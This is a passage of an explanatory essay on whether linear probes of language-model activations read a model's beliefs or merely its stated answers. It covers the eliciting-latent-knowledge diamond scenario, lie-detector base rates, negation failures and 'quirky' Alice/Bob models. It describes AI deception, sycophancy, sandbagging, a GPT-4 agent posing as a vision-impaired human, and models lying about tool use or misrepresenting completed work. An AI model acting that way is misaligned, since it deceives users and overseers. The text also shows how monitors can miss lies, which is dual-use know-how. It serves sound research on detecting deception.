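# Why agreement between internal probes and model outputs is least informative where elicitation matters

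## What is compared when a probe and a model's answer agree?

A probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal state as input and predicts some property of the material the network is processing. Researchers have trained probes to predict whether a sentence is true, whether an answer is correct and whether a statement is a lie. These probes interest AI safety researchers because a language model's text can be a poor guide to the information inside the model. For example, a model may agree with a user's mistake, deliberately do badly on a test or conceal a goal. A probe that read the model's internal information directly would show where the text differs from it.

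*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compares two standard ways to get a verdict on a factual question from a language model. Querying means putting the question to the model and looking at the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Probing means feeding in the question with a candidate answer attached and passing the model's hidden state to a classifier. When asked whether Sting is a police officer, the model gave a high probability to "yes", while a probe on its hidden state favoured "no". But people trust probes largely because, on ordinary questions, the probe's verdict matches the model's answer or the known truth.

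### Activations and linear probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations or the hidden state, and revises the list over a series of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token. A token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, so researchers usually read the activations at the last token, where they can reflect the whole sentence.

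Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fit their probes in the usual way. They take sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and label each one 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. They run every sentence through the model and record the activations at the final full stop, in one chosen layer. They subtract the average over the training sentences, which leaves a list of numbers *h* for each sentence. Logistic regression then finds a list of weights *w*, one for each number, such that

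p(true) = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

comes out near 1 for the true sentences and near 0 for the false ones. The model itself does not change. The weights pick out a direction in the space of activations, which the literature calls a truth direction, and the probe's score depends on how far along it a sentence lies. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. The labels supply all of the meaning, and if one relabelled the same sentences by whether they mention France, the same procedure would produce a France detector.

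A probe might therefore succeed by picking up wording that happens to correlate with the labels. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested for this by training probes on one kind of statement and trying them on another, using simple claims that the models were very likely to understand, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports a baseline for one of these tests. A classifier that saw only the wording, trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, reached an accuracy of 0.49, where guessing gives 0.50. The published probes on the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models both reached 0.97, so the activations clearly carry something beyond the wording.

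It is less certain what a probe detects. Marks and Tegmark worried that a probe might track how probable text is, so they built a control set of nonfactual text with likely and unlikely endings. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), truth probes may still track coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

### How to read the scores

Two measures recur in this literature. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Balanced accuracy, which requires a cut-off score, is the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives that the detector classifies correctly. For a lie detector, those are the share of lies it flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag. Random guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

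Suppose a probe gives three true sentences the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false sentences 0.6 and 0.1. The true sentence scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a true and a false sentence, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe correctly classifies two of the three true sentences and one of the two false ones, for a balanced accuracy of 58%. Moving the cut-off to 0.7 raises the balanced accuracy to 83% but leaves the scores, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged.

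An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed, not uninformative. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities, and from the fourth layer onward the probes were almost perfect on such statements. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, calling true sentences false and false ones true. The same training produced a probe that handled both kinds of statement only in the middle layers. The early probes relied on a feature that correlates with truth in plain sentences and with falsehood in negated ones, which tests on plain sentences alone could not have revealed.

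Comparing a probe's AUROC with the accuracy of a model's answers can also mislead. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions were invalid, but the model answered YES every time, so its balanced accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. Most of this gap came from the model's cut-off between YES and NO, not from hidden knowledge. The model's output scores favoured YES by a smaller margin when the conclusion was invalid, and that margin, which can be read without a probe, had an AUROC of 0.89. Correcting the cut-off with a single fitted number raised the answers' accuracy to 81%. When both are measured by AUROC, the probe's advantage is much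 smaller, at 0.96 against 0.89.

### The world, the belief and the statement

Ordinary talk about whether a model "tells the truth" conflates three things: how the world is, what the model believes and what it states. "Belief" here means the answer that the model's own information supports, whether or not language models have minds. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to define an answer as truthful if it is true, and as honest if it gives the value that the system itself considers most probable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly defines dishonesty as stating something the system believes is false, and incompetence as stating a falsehood it believes is true.

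The table shows where the three can part, using the question of which city is the capital of Australia.

| Case | The world | The model's belief | The stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, honest answer | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra |
| Sincere error | Canberra | Sydney | Sydney |
| Sycophancy (the user has insisted on Sydney) | Canberra | Canberra | Sydney |
| Sandbagging (the model fails a test on purpose) | Canberra | Canberra | Sydney |
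| Strategic deception (the false answer serves a goal) | Canberra | Canberra | Sydney |
| Hallucination without the knowledge | Canberra | Sydney, or nothing definite | Sydney |
| Hallucination despite the knowledge | Canberra | Canberra | Sydney |
| A lie that happens to be true | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra |

Marks and Tegmark cite a case of strategic deception in which an agent built on GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by posing as a human with impaired vision. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot, so in this case its belief could be read in the text.

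Hallucination takes up two rows because the word covers any fluent factual mistake. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates mistakes a model makes because it lacks the answer from mistakes it makes despite having it, and finds that the second kind is common across models and datasets. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and similar discussions concern information that a model has even when it answers wrongly. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, 2026) makes a similar distinction by rephrasing the question without changing its meaning. If some version gets the right answer, the knowledge was accessible and the model misapplied it. If none does, the knowledge may be missing or may be stored where no prompt reaches it, and Kim concedes that nobody can distinguish these cases from the outside. A model that misapplies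 its knowledge is not lying, so a gap between what it believes and what it says does not by itself show an intention to mislead.

The last row follows from a definition in current use. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trains probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. Such a statement can be true by accident, in which case a perfect lie detector would flag it but a perfect truth probe would pass it.

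An example is an agreeing case if the stated answer matches the probe's target and a diverging case if it does not, so the choice of target matters. A sincere error is an agreeing case for a probe of belief but a diverging case for a probe of truth. Sycophancy, sandbagging and strategic deception, as they appear in the table, are diverging cases for both.

### The diamond in the vault

The best-known statement of this problem, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), predates most work on truth probes. The Alignment Research Center report describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed series of actions and forecasts what the security camera will show. The system then carries out plans whose forecast video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for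 anyone to follow, and a plan that leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal or doctors the camera can yield the same video as one that keeps the diamond safe. To forecast the video from a doctored camera correctly, the predictor must have information about the tampering. Latent knowledge is information like this, which the predictor has and uses but does not report.

The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?". The developers train it on simple scenarios in which a person can be sure what happened, including some with clumsy, obvious tampering, and hope it will also answer honestly in complicated ones.

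Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and answers accordingly. The human simulator uses only the video and the list of actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares their answers in a table. When the camera shows a diamond, both answer "Yes" if the diamond is there, but if it has gone, the translator answers "No" and the simulator still answers "Yes".

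In the training scenarios people always judge correctly, so the two reporters give identical answers and fit the data equally well. If the labellers do make mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it copies those mistakes. To improve the labels, the report considers having a person plan the tampering and then label the results, since the planner knows things an onlooker would miss. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough onlooker would fit those labels too, and it would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands.

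This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, and they say it is not obvious which reporter training would produce. Friedl and colleagues have since formalised the argument, proving that even with flawless feedback during training, a method that judges a system only by its behaviour cannot guarantee an honest one. Neither work estimates how often the bad outcome would occur, which would have to be measured by experiment.

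A probe is a very simple reporter. On that basis, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) applies the problem to language models, where the same ambiguity arises. When a probe is trained in contexts where the model answers correctly, the training can be described as a search for either the correct answer or "what the model will output".

### Why outputs serve as the check

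Researchers check probes against the model's own answers mainly because those answers are easy to get. Asking the model what it thinks is, as EleutherAI notes, the most common approach in practice. It needs no access to activations and can yield a graded score. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues ask the model whether it responded truthfully, then compare the probability of the reply that admits a falsehood with that of the reply that denies it. A probe should beat this self-report baseline to be worth using.

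The other reason is that labels for hidden beliefs are hard to get. Hollinsworth and colleagues could label 163,016 transcripts largely because the text of each one is enough to determine its label, for example when the model contradicts a fact given earlier in the conversation. Such labels work for any competent model. When a model denies having a hidden goal, the text is not enough, because the same denial can be a lie from one model and honest from another. Labeling it requires knowing how the model was trained or questioning it carefully. According to *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), the labels that probes learn from bring in information from outside the model, which makes it harder to read a probe's output as the model's own belief.

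Researchers test probes where labels are easy to get, on questions that the model can answer and has no reason to answer falsely. On most of those questions, the correct answer, the model's belief and its statement agree, so a probe that matches one of them matches all three. Such a match may show little about how the probe performs when the three differ, which is when people want to use it.

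## Why does agreement on ordinary questions say little about the cases that matter?

The two reporters in the diamond story correspond to two kinds of probe. A truth-tracking probe follows its target even when the model says something else, while an answer-tracking probe follows what the model says or what the situation calls for it to say. The two probes give different verdicts only when the target and the answer diverge. Such cases are rare in ordinary use, so an answer-tracking probe can easily score well overall while getting all of them wrong.

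### Accuracy and agreement

Take questions with only two possible answers, yes and no. Let *d* be the share of diverging cases, *a* the probe's accuracy on agreeing cases and *r* its accuracy on diverging cases. On an agreeing case, a probe that hits the target also matches the stated answer. On a diverging case the stated answer is the wrong one, so the probe matches either the target or the stated answer and never both. Therefore:

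accuracy = (1 − d)a + dr

agreement with the stated answer = (1 − d)a + d(1 − r)

The two formulas differ only in the last term, where a larger *r* raises accuracy and lowers agreement. For given values of *a* and *d*, each one-point increase in agreement therefore means a one-point drop in accuracy.

Suppose that 2% of 10,000 questions are diverging cases and that the probe is right on 99% of the agreeing ones, which gives 9,702 correct verdicts. If the probe also gets all 200 diverging cases right (r = 1), its accuracy is 99.0% and its agreement with the model is 97.0%. If it gets all 200 wrong (r = 0), its accuracy is 97.0% and its agreement is 99.0%. A researcher who chose between these two probes by agreement would therefore choose the one that misses every false statement.

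Accuracy ranks the two probes correctly, but only two percentage points separate a probe that gets every diverging case right from one that gets them all wrong. Copying the model's stated answer, without using a probe, would give 98%. A probe that guessed at random on the diverging cases would score about 99%.

In practice, *a* also varies between probes, which makes agreement even harder to interpret. A truth-tracking probe with *a* = 0.99 and *r* = 1 agrees with the model 97.0% of the time, but a probe with *a* = 0.97 and *r* = 0 agrees 97.1%.

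The failure becomes obvious only when the mix of cases changes. Imagine a setting in which half of the model's answers are false and the model knows it, perhaps a test that it has a reason to fail. The probe with r = 0 drops from 97% accuracy to 49.5%, while its agreement with the model rises to 99.5%. (When a question has more than two possible answers, a probe can miss the target without matching the stated answer, so agreement on the diverging cases is at most 1 − r. The formula for accuracy stays the same.)

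### How much one test question can show

Bayes' rule gives the same result. The odds between two hypotheses after an observation are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

Suppose a probe is either truth-tracking or answer-tracking, and either kind would be right on 99% of agreeing cases. A correct verdict on an agreeing case then has a probability of 0.99 under both hypotheses, and an incorrect one has a probability of 0.01 under both, so the likelihood ratio is 1 whether the verdict is correct or not. Even ten thousand agreeing cases, however varied their subjects, would leave the odds between the two hypotheses unchanged. The ratio would differ from 1 if one kind of probe were more accurate on agreeing cases, but nobody has a reason in advance to expect the truth-tracking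 kind to be the more accurate one.

Fitting a probe involves the same ambiguity. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) uses the term "perfect aliasing" for cases where two candidate labels are identical on all of the fitting data. The paper demonstrates this in a game where probes that make no errors on honest answers give opposite readings of lies.

A diverging case carries much more information. Suppose a truth-tracking probe would be correct on 90% of such cases and an answer-tracking probe on 10%. Starting from even odds, one correct result makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of truth-tracking, and a second makes them 81 to 1. If the second result is wrong instead, the odds return to even.

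Deciding between two fixed hypotheses is easier than measuring *r*, which could lie anywhere from 0 to 1. With twenty diverging cases, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points if *r* is near 0.5 and about 13 points if it is near 0.9. Keeping the margin within five points for any value of *r* takes about 385 diverging cases. If 2% of answers diverge, a researcher would need to ask about 19,000 ordinary questions to get that many, and would still have to recognise which answers diverged.

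### Silence and alarms

Now suppose that someone uses the probe as a lie detector. The target is the model's belief, and "lie" is short for any knowing falsehood. The detector raises an alarm when the probe's verdict differs from the stated answer and stays silent when they match. Silence is therefore the same thing as agreement, and its worth depends on *r*:

chance of a lie after silence = d(1 − r) / [d(1 − r) + (1 − d)a]

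chance of a lie after an alarm = dr / [dr + (1 − d)(1 − a)]

Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers are lies and *a* = 0.99. A probe with *r* = 0.9 flags 180 of the lies and wrongly flags 98 honest answers. Of the 9,722 answers it doesn't flag, 20 are lies, so an unflagged answer has a 0.2% chance of being a lie, compared with 2% for answers overall. A probe with *r* = 0 flags none of the lies, so the chance stays at 2%. The table gives the figures for four values of *r*. All columns assume *a* = 0.99, and all but the last assume that 2% of answers are lies.

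| Accuracy on lies (r) | Overall accuracy | Agreement | Chance of a lie after silence | Chance of a lie after an alarm | The same, if 1 answer in 1,000 is a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0% | 67% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 98.8% | 97.2% | 0.2% | 65% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 1.0% | 51% | 5% |
| 0 | 97.0% | 99.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |

Agreement is the only column an operator can fill in without knowing which answers were lies, and it is higher for the worse probe. The probe that catches every lie raises 298 alarms in 10,000 answers, while the probe that catches none raises 98. To a team that counts alarms, the second looks like a reliable monitor on an honest model.

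Alarms are also less reliable when lies are rarer. At r = 0.9, an alarm means a 65% chance of a lie if 2% of answers are lies, 48% if 1% are, and 8% if 0.1% are. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) works through the 1% case for detectors of fake images. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) applied the same calculation to language models that judge whether other models' output contains hidden intentions. It found that the judges' high precision (the share of alarms that are correct) came from test sets in which such intentions were common, and that precision collapsed when 5% of cases contained them.

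AUROC does not show this, because it does not depend on the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a defence whose precision varies more than tenfold with the frequency of attacks while its AUROC stays the same. The paper also shows that improvement has to come from interfering with fewer harmless interactions. If one interaction in a thousand is an attack, a defence that stops 90% of attacks reaches a precision of 47% when it wrongly interferes with one harmless interaction in a thousand, instead of one in a hundred.

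Real base rates are nearer to the low end. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had an AI grader label ChatGPT traffic from GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Per 100,000 turns, the grader found about 207 in which the model lied about its use of tools and 259 in which it misrepresented the work it had completed. If a probe caught 90% of the lies about tools and wrongly flagged 1% of all other turns, only 16% of its alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, it could flag at most about one in 540 of the other turns.

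These rates also differ between models. GPT-5.2 had lied about tools 65 times per 100,000 turns, so the same probe's alarms would have been correct only 6% of the time on that model. In the other direction, OpenAI forecast from simulations that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent its completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. An operator who assumes that alarms are correct as often on a new model as on an old one can be wrong by a factor of three, even if the probe is unchanged.

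Strategic deception may be much rarer than everyday misreporting, but nobody has measured how often it occurs. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its method can detect behaviours as rare as about one message in 200,000, though finding some of them depends on the model reasoning legibly. If strategic deception were that rare, only about one in 2,200 alarms from a probe with r = 0.9 and a = 0.99 would be correct.

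### What agreement does establish

Agreement on ordinary questions is still useful. A probe that matches the model on only 60% of easy factual questions is broken, and the test that reveals this is easy to run. Agreement on these questions also measures *a*, which sets the rate of false alarms. If *a* were 0.95 instead of 0.99, the chance of a lie after an alarm in the main example would fall from 65% to 27%. So a developer has good reason to run the ordinary tests and reject probes that fail them. But passing them does not give a value for *r* unless something connects *r* to *a*. Defenders of probes can point to two such connections.

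### Independent errors

If a probe and a model erred independently, their agreement would be strong evidence, because they would rarely make the same mistake. When the target is the truth, the diverging cases are the 2% of questions that the model gets wrong. Independence means that the probe is as accurate when the model is wrong as when it is right, or r = a. If both values are 0.99, the model and the probe would be wrong together on only 2 questions in 10,000. An answer they agreed on would then have a 0.02% chance of being wrong, a hundredth of the model's 2% error rate.

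But r = a is precisely what the ordinary tests left open. To assume independence is to assume the answer.

There are also reasons to doubt that the probe and the model err independently. The probe reads the same activations from which the model computes its answer, and at the last layer those activations feed directly into the choice of the next word. If the model misreads a question, the activations that the probe reads reflect that mistake. Even without a direct link, a shared cause can make the errors coincide. Suppose 90% of questions are easy and 10% are hard, and the model and probe each err on 1% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, independently within each group. Each is then wrong on 3.9% of all questions. If their errors were fully independent, both would be wrong on 0.15% of questions, but they are both wrong on 0.91%, six times as many, because both err more often on the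 hard ones. The probe is right on 97% of the questions that the model gets right and on 77% of those that it gets wrong.

Question difficulty has an effect of this kind in real models. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether activations early in a model's reasoning predict that its final answer will be correct. Across different questions, the activations added little to a baseline that included question difficulty. They could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question, so they held some information beyond difficulty.

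Other results also suggest that probes and outputs are partly independent. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) first predicted whether a model's second answer was correct using signals available without a probe, including the model's stated confidence, its verdict when asked to check its answer and the probability it gave to its words. Together these signals reached an AUROC of 0.915, and adding a probe raised this to 0.934. The probe helped more in predicting whether the model would change its answer, raising the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.958. It therefore held information that the outputs lacked, but apparently more about what the model would do than about whether it was right. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports a wider separation, in which the activations showed clearly when a chain of reasoning was running on corrupted input but the model's stated confidence did not.

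A probe can recover the right answer when the model gives the wrong one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), the model had to pick out one value from many candidates. A linear probe on the last layer identified the correct value in 73.9% of the trials the model got wrong, compared with about 2% for guessing. This is strong evidence that the last layer contained the correct value, but weaker evidence for the independence reply, because the researchers trained the probe on those errors. A probe trained only on the model's correct answers might have learned to read the value the model was about to give.

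Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested ordinary correctness probes and found that their outputs often matched the model's assessment of its own answer when that assessment was wrong.

An honest mistake on a hard question is partly random, but a model lies in particular circumstances and for reasons that its activations may also reflect. The value of *r* can therefore differ between honest mistakes and lies, and between kinds of lie. A value measured on trivia mistakes is not enough to predict how well the probe will work on a model that is hiding a goal.

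### Truth first, override later

The other connection is more specific to neural networks. Perhaps a model that gives a false answer first computes the true one in its middle layers, and later layers replace it. A probe on the middle layers would then detect the true answer in the same form as when the model answers honestly, so its record on cases where it agrees with the output would also hold for false answers. If so, r is close to a when the probe is on the right layer.

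Some evidence suggests that probes can detect a model's knowledge even when its output is wrong. Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever a certain name appeared in the prompt, and found that middle-layer probes could usually recover the model's knowledge regardless of its output. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for the same pattern in sycophancy. The study ranked attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, first by how much their output differed between true and false statements, and then by how much it differed between prompts in which a user held a wrong opinion and prompts in which the user held a correct one. In twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the two rankings shared 40% to 87% of their top heads.

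Pandey then switched off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Its rate of giving in to users rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging facts stayed at about 70%. The heads evidently carry a signal that a claim is wrong, which the model uses to resist pressure. Pandey also cites work by Halawi and colleagues, in which models shown examples with false labels computed the correct label in intermediate layers before later layers copied the wrong one.

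Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results in *When Truth Is Overridden*. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions, each prefaced by a user's wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". On average, the models adopted the user's answer 63.7% of the time. To see when this happened, they converted the activations at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. In the first ten layers, the model favoured neither the correct answer nor the user's. Between about layers 16 and 19, it moved towards the correct answer if the user had offered no opinion, and towards the user's answer if the user had. When the user had offered an opinion, the model did not strongly favour the correct answer at any layer, so later layers had no settled answer to override, despite the paper's title.

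The two findings are compatible. Wang and colleagues measured which answer the model favoured, while Pandey measured a signal that something was wrong. A model could carry that signal without favouring the right answer, and a probe needs only the signal. But this is a weaker claim than "truth first, override later", and it does not imply that *r* equals *a*. When Pandey transferred probes between the sycophancy and factual tasks in Gemma, they reached an AUROC of 0.83, well above chance but well below the near-perfect scores that probes get on plain statements. Most of this evidence also comes from factual questions where a user or an instruction pushes for the wrong answer, so it does not show how a model represents the truth when it has learned to lie in training.

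Even if the claim were true, the developer would still have to choose which layer to probe. Probes at many depths do almost perfectly on agreeing cases, so ordinary tests barely distinguish them. If the developer chooses among them by agreement with the model's output over a mixed sample, this method favours the layer with the smallest *r*, which is likely to be a late one.

Sometimes a model may give a false answer because it has come to believe it, which leaves no hidden truth for the output to override. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept to this identity under most questioning, and they argue that the prompt had changed its belief instead of making it lie. If they are right, a probe result that matched the stated answer would be correct, and a researcher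 who scored it as a missed lie would be counting a correct reading as an error.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. To check a new test of honesty, for example, they would compare its scores with those from another honesty test. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, called such agreement convergent validity and argued that a test also needs discriminant validity, which means it must not correlate too highly with measures of things it is supposed to differ from.

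Their classic example is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its parts, which used different kinds of task, correlated with one another at between 0.23 and 0.31. The same parts correlated at between 0.29 and 0.40 with parts of a general mental alertness test, again across different kinds of task. They were at least as closely related to mental alertness as to each other, so the results gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability.

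The probe in the main example fails in the same way. If true answers are split evenly between yes and no and mistakes fall evenly on both, the verdicts of the probe with r = 0 correlate at 0.94 with the truth, which in psychology would count as extraordinary convergent validity. But they correlate at 0.98 with the stated answer, whereas a truth probe should track the truth more closely than what the model says. On cases where the stated answer is true, the two correlations would be identical, so no amount of data from those cases could show which of the two the probe tracks more closely.

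Campbell and Fiske also explain why agreement between similar instruments should count for less. They treat independence as a matter of degree. Agreement between two very similar methods shows reliability, meaning that a measurement repeats, while agreement between very different methods shows validity, meaning that it measures the intended thing. When schoolchildren rated their classmates, the ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Most of what the ratings had in common came from the method. A probe and an output that arise from the same activations, on the same prompt, are more like two ratings by the same classmates than like two separate methods.

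Researchers still use the framework, and *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* proposes a modern statistical version that keeps the original guidelines. Applied to language models, the framework tends to show that methods agree on a trait more often than they distinguish it from other traits. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) compared three ways of measuring six personality traits in models that simulate human users. Two methods gave correlated scores for the same trait in 99% of 360 tests. That correlation was higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method in only 71% of tests, and 68% met every criterion.

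The discriminant test for a probe requires cases where the model's output differs from its belief, with labels we can trust. Smith and colleagues argue that we lack such cases for strategic deception, because the label has to establish what the model was aiming for as well as what it believed. A detector built on simpler lies might still generalise to strategic deception, as classifiers have in many other areas of machine learning, but they point out that checking this would require the same missing examples.

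## Can a probe pass every test on honest answers and still not read the truth?

Well-labelled examples of strategic deception are scarce, but researchers can make simpler diverging cases by misleading a model, negating the sentences it reads, or training it to give false answers to questions they can check. Four groups tried this between 2022 and 2024. In 2026, Jayabahu followed with a game that separates the truth from the answer a model is supposed to give.

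### Misleading prompts

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a probe that needs no truth labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no". It then looks for a direction that gives the two statements probabilities *p* and *q* with the smallest possible value of

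(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first term is large when the probabilities do not add up to 1, and the second rules out giving both statements 0.5. Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for their bias towards one answer.

Burns and colleagues tried to make models' answers less reliable by starting each prompt with several wrongly answered questions. Most models did about as well as before, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe was not simply copying the model's output.

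This experiment was not clearly a test on lies. A prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar prompt may have caused the errors, and the model may not have been imitating false answers. The result also depended on which part of the model the probe used. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the question, and a decoder, which produces the answer. The robust probe used the encoder. The accuracy of a probe on the decoder fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as the accuracy of the model's output.

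The scoring also could not have revealed a probe that had true and false reversed. Without labels, CCS cannot determine which end of its direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy on the test set. A probe that was wrong about every question would have scored 100%. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the method on lies, and that it might need changes to recover the truth instead of the model's output.

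### Negated sentences

A much simpler change, negating the test sentences, was enough to make some probes fail. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained small neural networks on labelled statements, following a design by Azaria and Mitchell, and applied them to a Llama model with 33 billion parameters. When they trained the probes on other subjects and tested them on scientific facts, accuracy was 81% to 83%. It fell to between 37% and 41% when they negated the test sentences, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On negated sentences about companies, accuracy was 43% to 56%, and five of the six results on negated sentences were worse than guessing.

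More training data helped only a little. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative version of every test sentence, along with negated sentences on the other subject, accuracy rose to between 53% and 63%.

Their explanation is that a probe can learn any property that coincides with truth in its training data. "True and contains no negation" fits a set of affirmative sentences as well as "true" does, and so does "true and commonly believed". Adding negated sentences rules out the first, but ruling out the second requires true sentences that few people believe, and researchers can rarely label those with confidence.

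CCS did no better in their tests. On pairs of simple sentences and their negations, it met its two conditions almost perfectly but reached only 50% to 57% accuracy. At the last layer it gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, so it had mostly learned to detect negation. Logical consistency cannot prevent this kind of mistake, because properties other than truth satisfy it too. For example, the probability that a claim is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" also add up to 1.

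Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failures on negated sentences with two directions. In their account, the activations *h* for a statement are approximately

h ≈ m + tG + tpP,

where *m* is the average for the topic, *t* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. *G* is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both kinds of statement. *P* is a polarity-sensitive direction, which does the same for affirmative statements but runs the opposite way for negated ones.

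On affirmative statements *p* is always +1, so *t* and *tp* are the same label and a probe can learn only the sum G + P. Take a simple probe whose weights are the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones, which makes them proportional to G + P. For negated statements, the two averages differ by 2(G − P). The probe's scores for true and false negated statements therefore differ in proportion to

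(G + P) · (G − P) = |G|² − |P|².

If *G* is longer than *P*, the probe still tends to score true negated statements higher than false ones. If *G* and *P* are equally long, it cannot separate the two, and if *P* is longer, it scores the false ones higher. A long *P* in early layers would explain the reversed scores that Poulis and colleagues found there.

Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements makes it possible to distinguish the two directions. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, *G* separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. It also worked on German translations and on sentences joined by "and" or "or", none of which were in the training data.

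Bürger and colleagues then tested whether a classifier based on *G* could detect lies. The model played roles such as an estate agent selling a house that had termites in one version and no pests in the other. From 208 replies, they kept the 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful answers and set aside the ambiguous half. Their classifier and ordinary logistic regression were both trained only on the same simple factual statements, but theirs classified 94% of the remaining replies correctly and logistic regression 79%. The two methods had scored about the same on factual statements about new topics (93.9% and 94.6%), so that test did not reveal the difference.

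### Alice and Bob

Mallen and colleagues created many more diverging cases with their "quirky" models. They fine-tuned eight base models separately on each of 12 sets of two-answer questions, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a specific kind of mistake when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, a model given a "Bob" prompt accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the model's answers are correct, and tested them on Bob's.

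The models still had the knowledge when Bob's name appeared. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862 at the last layer, almost the same as the 0.867 on Alice's. The harder question is whether a probe trained only on Alice's prompts will also work on Bob's.

Mallen and colleagues report how much of the gap between Bob's answers and the truth such a probe closes. The gap runs from the AUROC of a probe trained to give Bob's answers to that of a probe trained on correct answers for Alice. Their best method, logistic regression on pairs of prompts, one ending in each possible answer, recovered 89% of the gap. On questions harder than any in its training data, it recovered 75%, reaching an AUROC of 0.79 where the two ends were 0.53 and 0.87.

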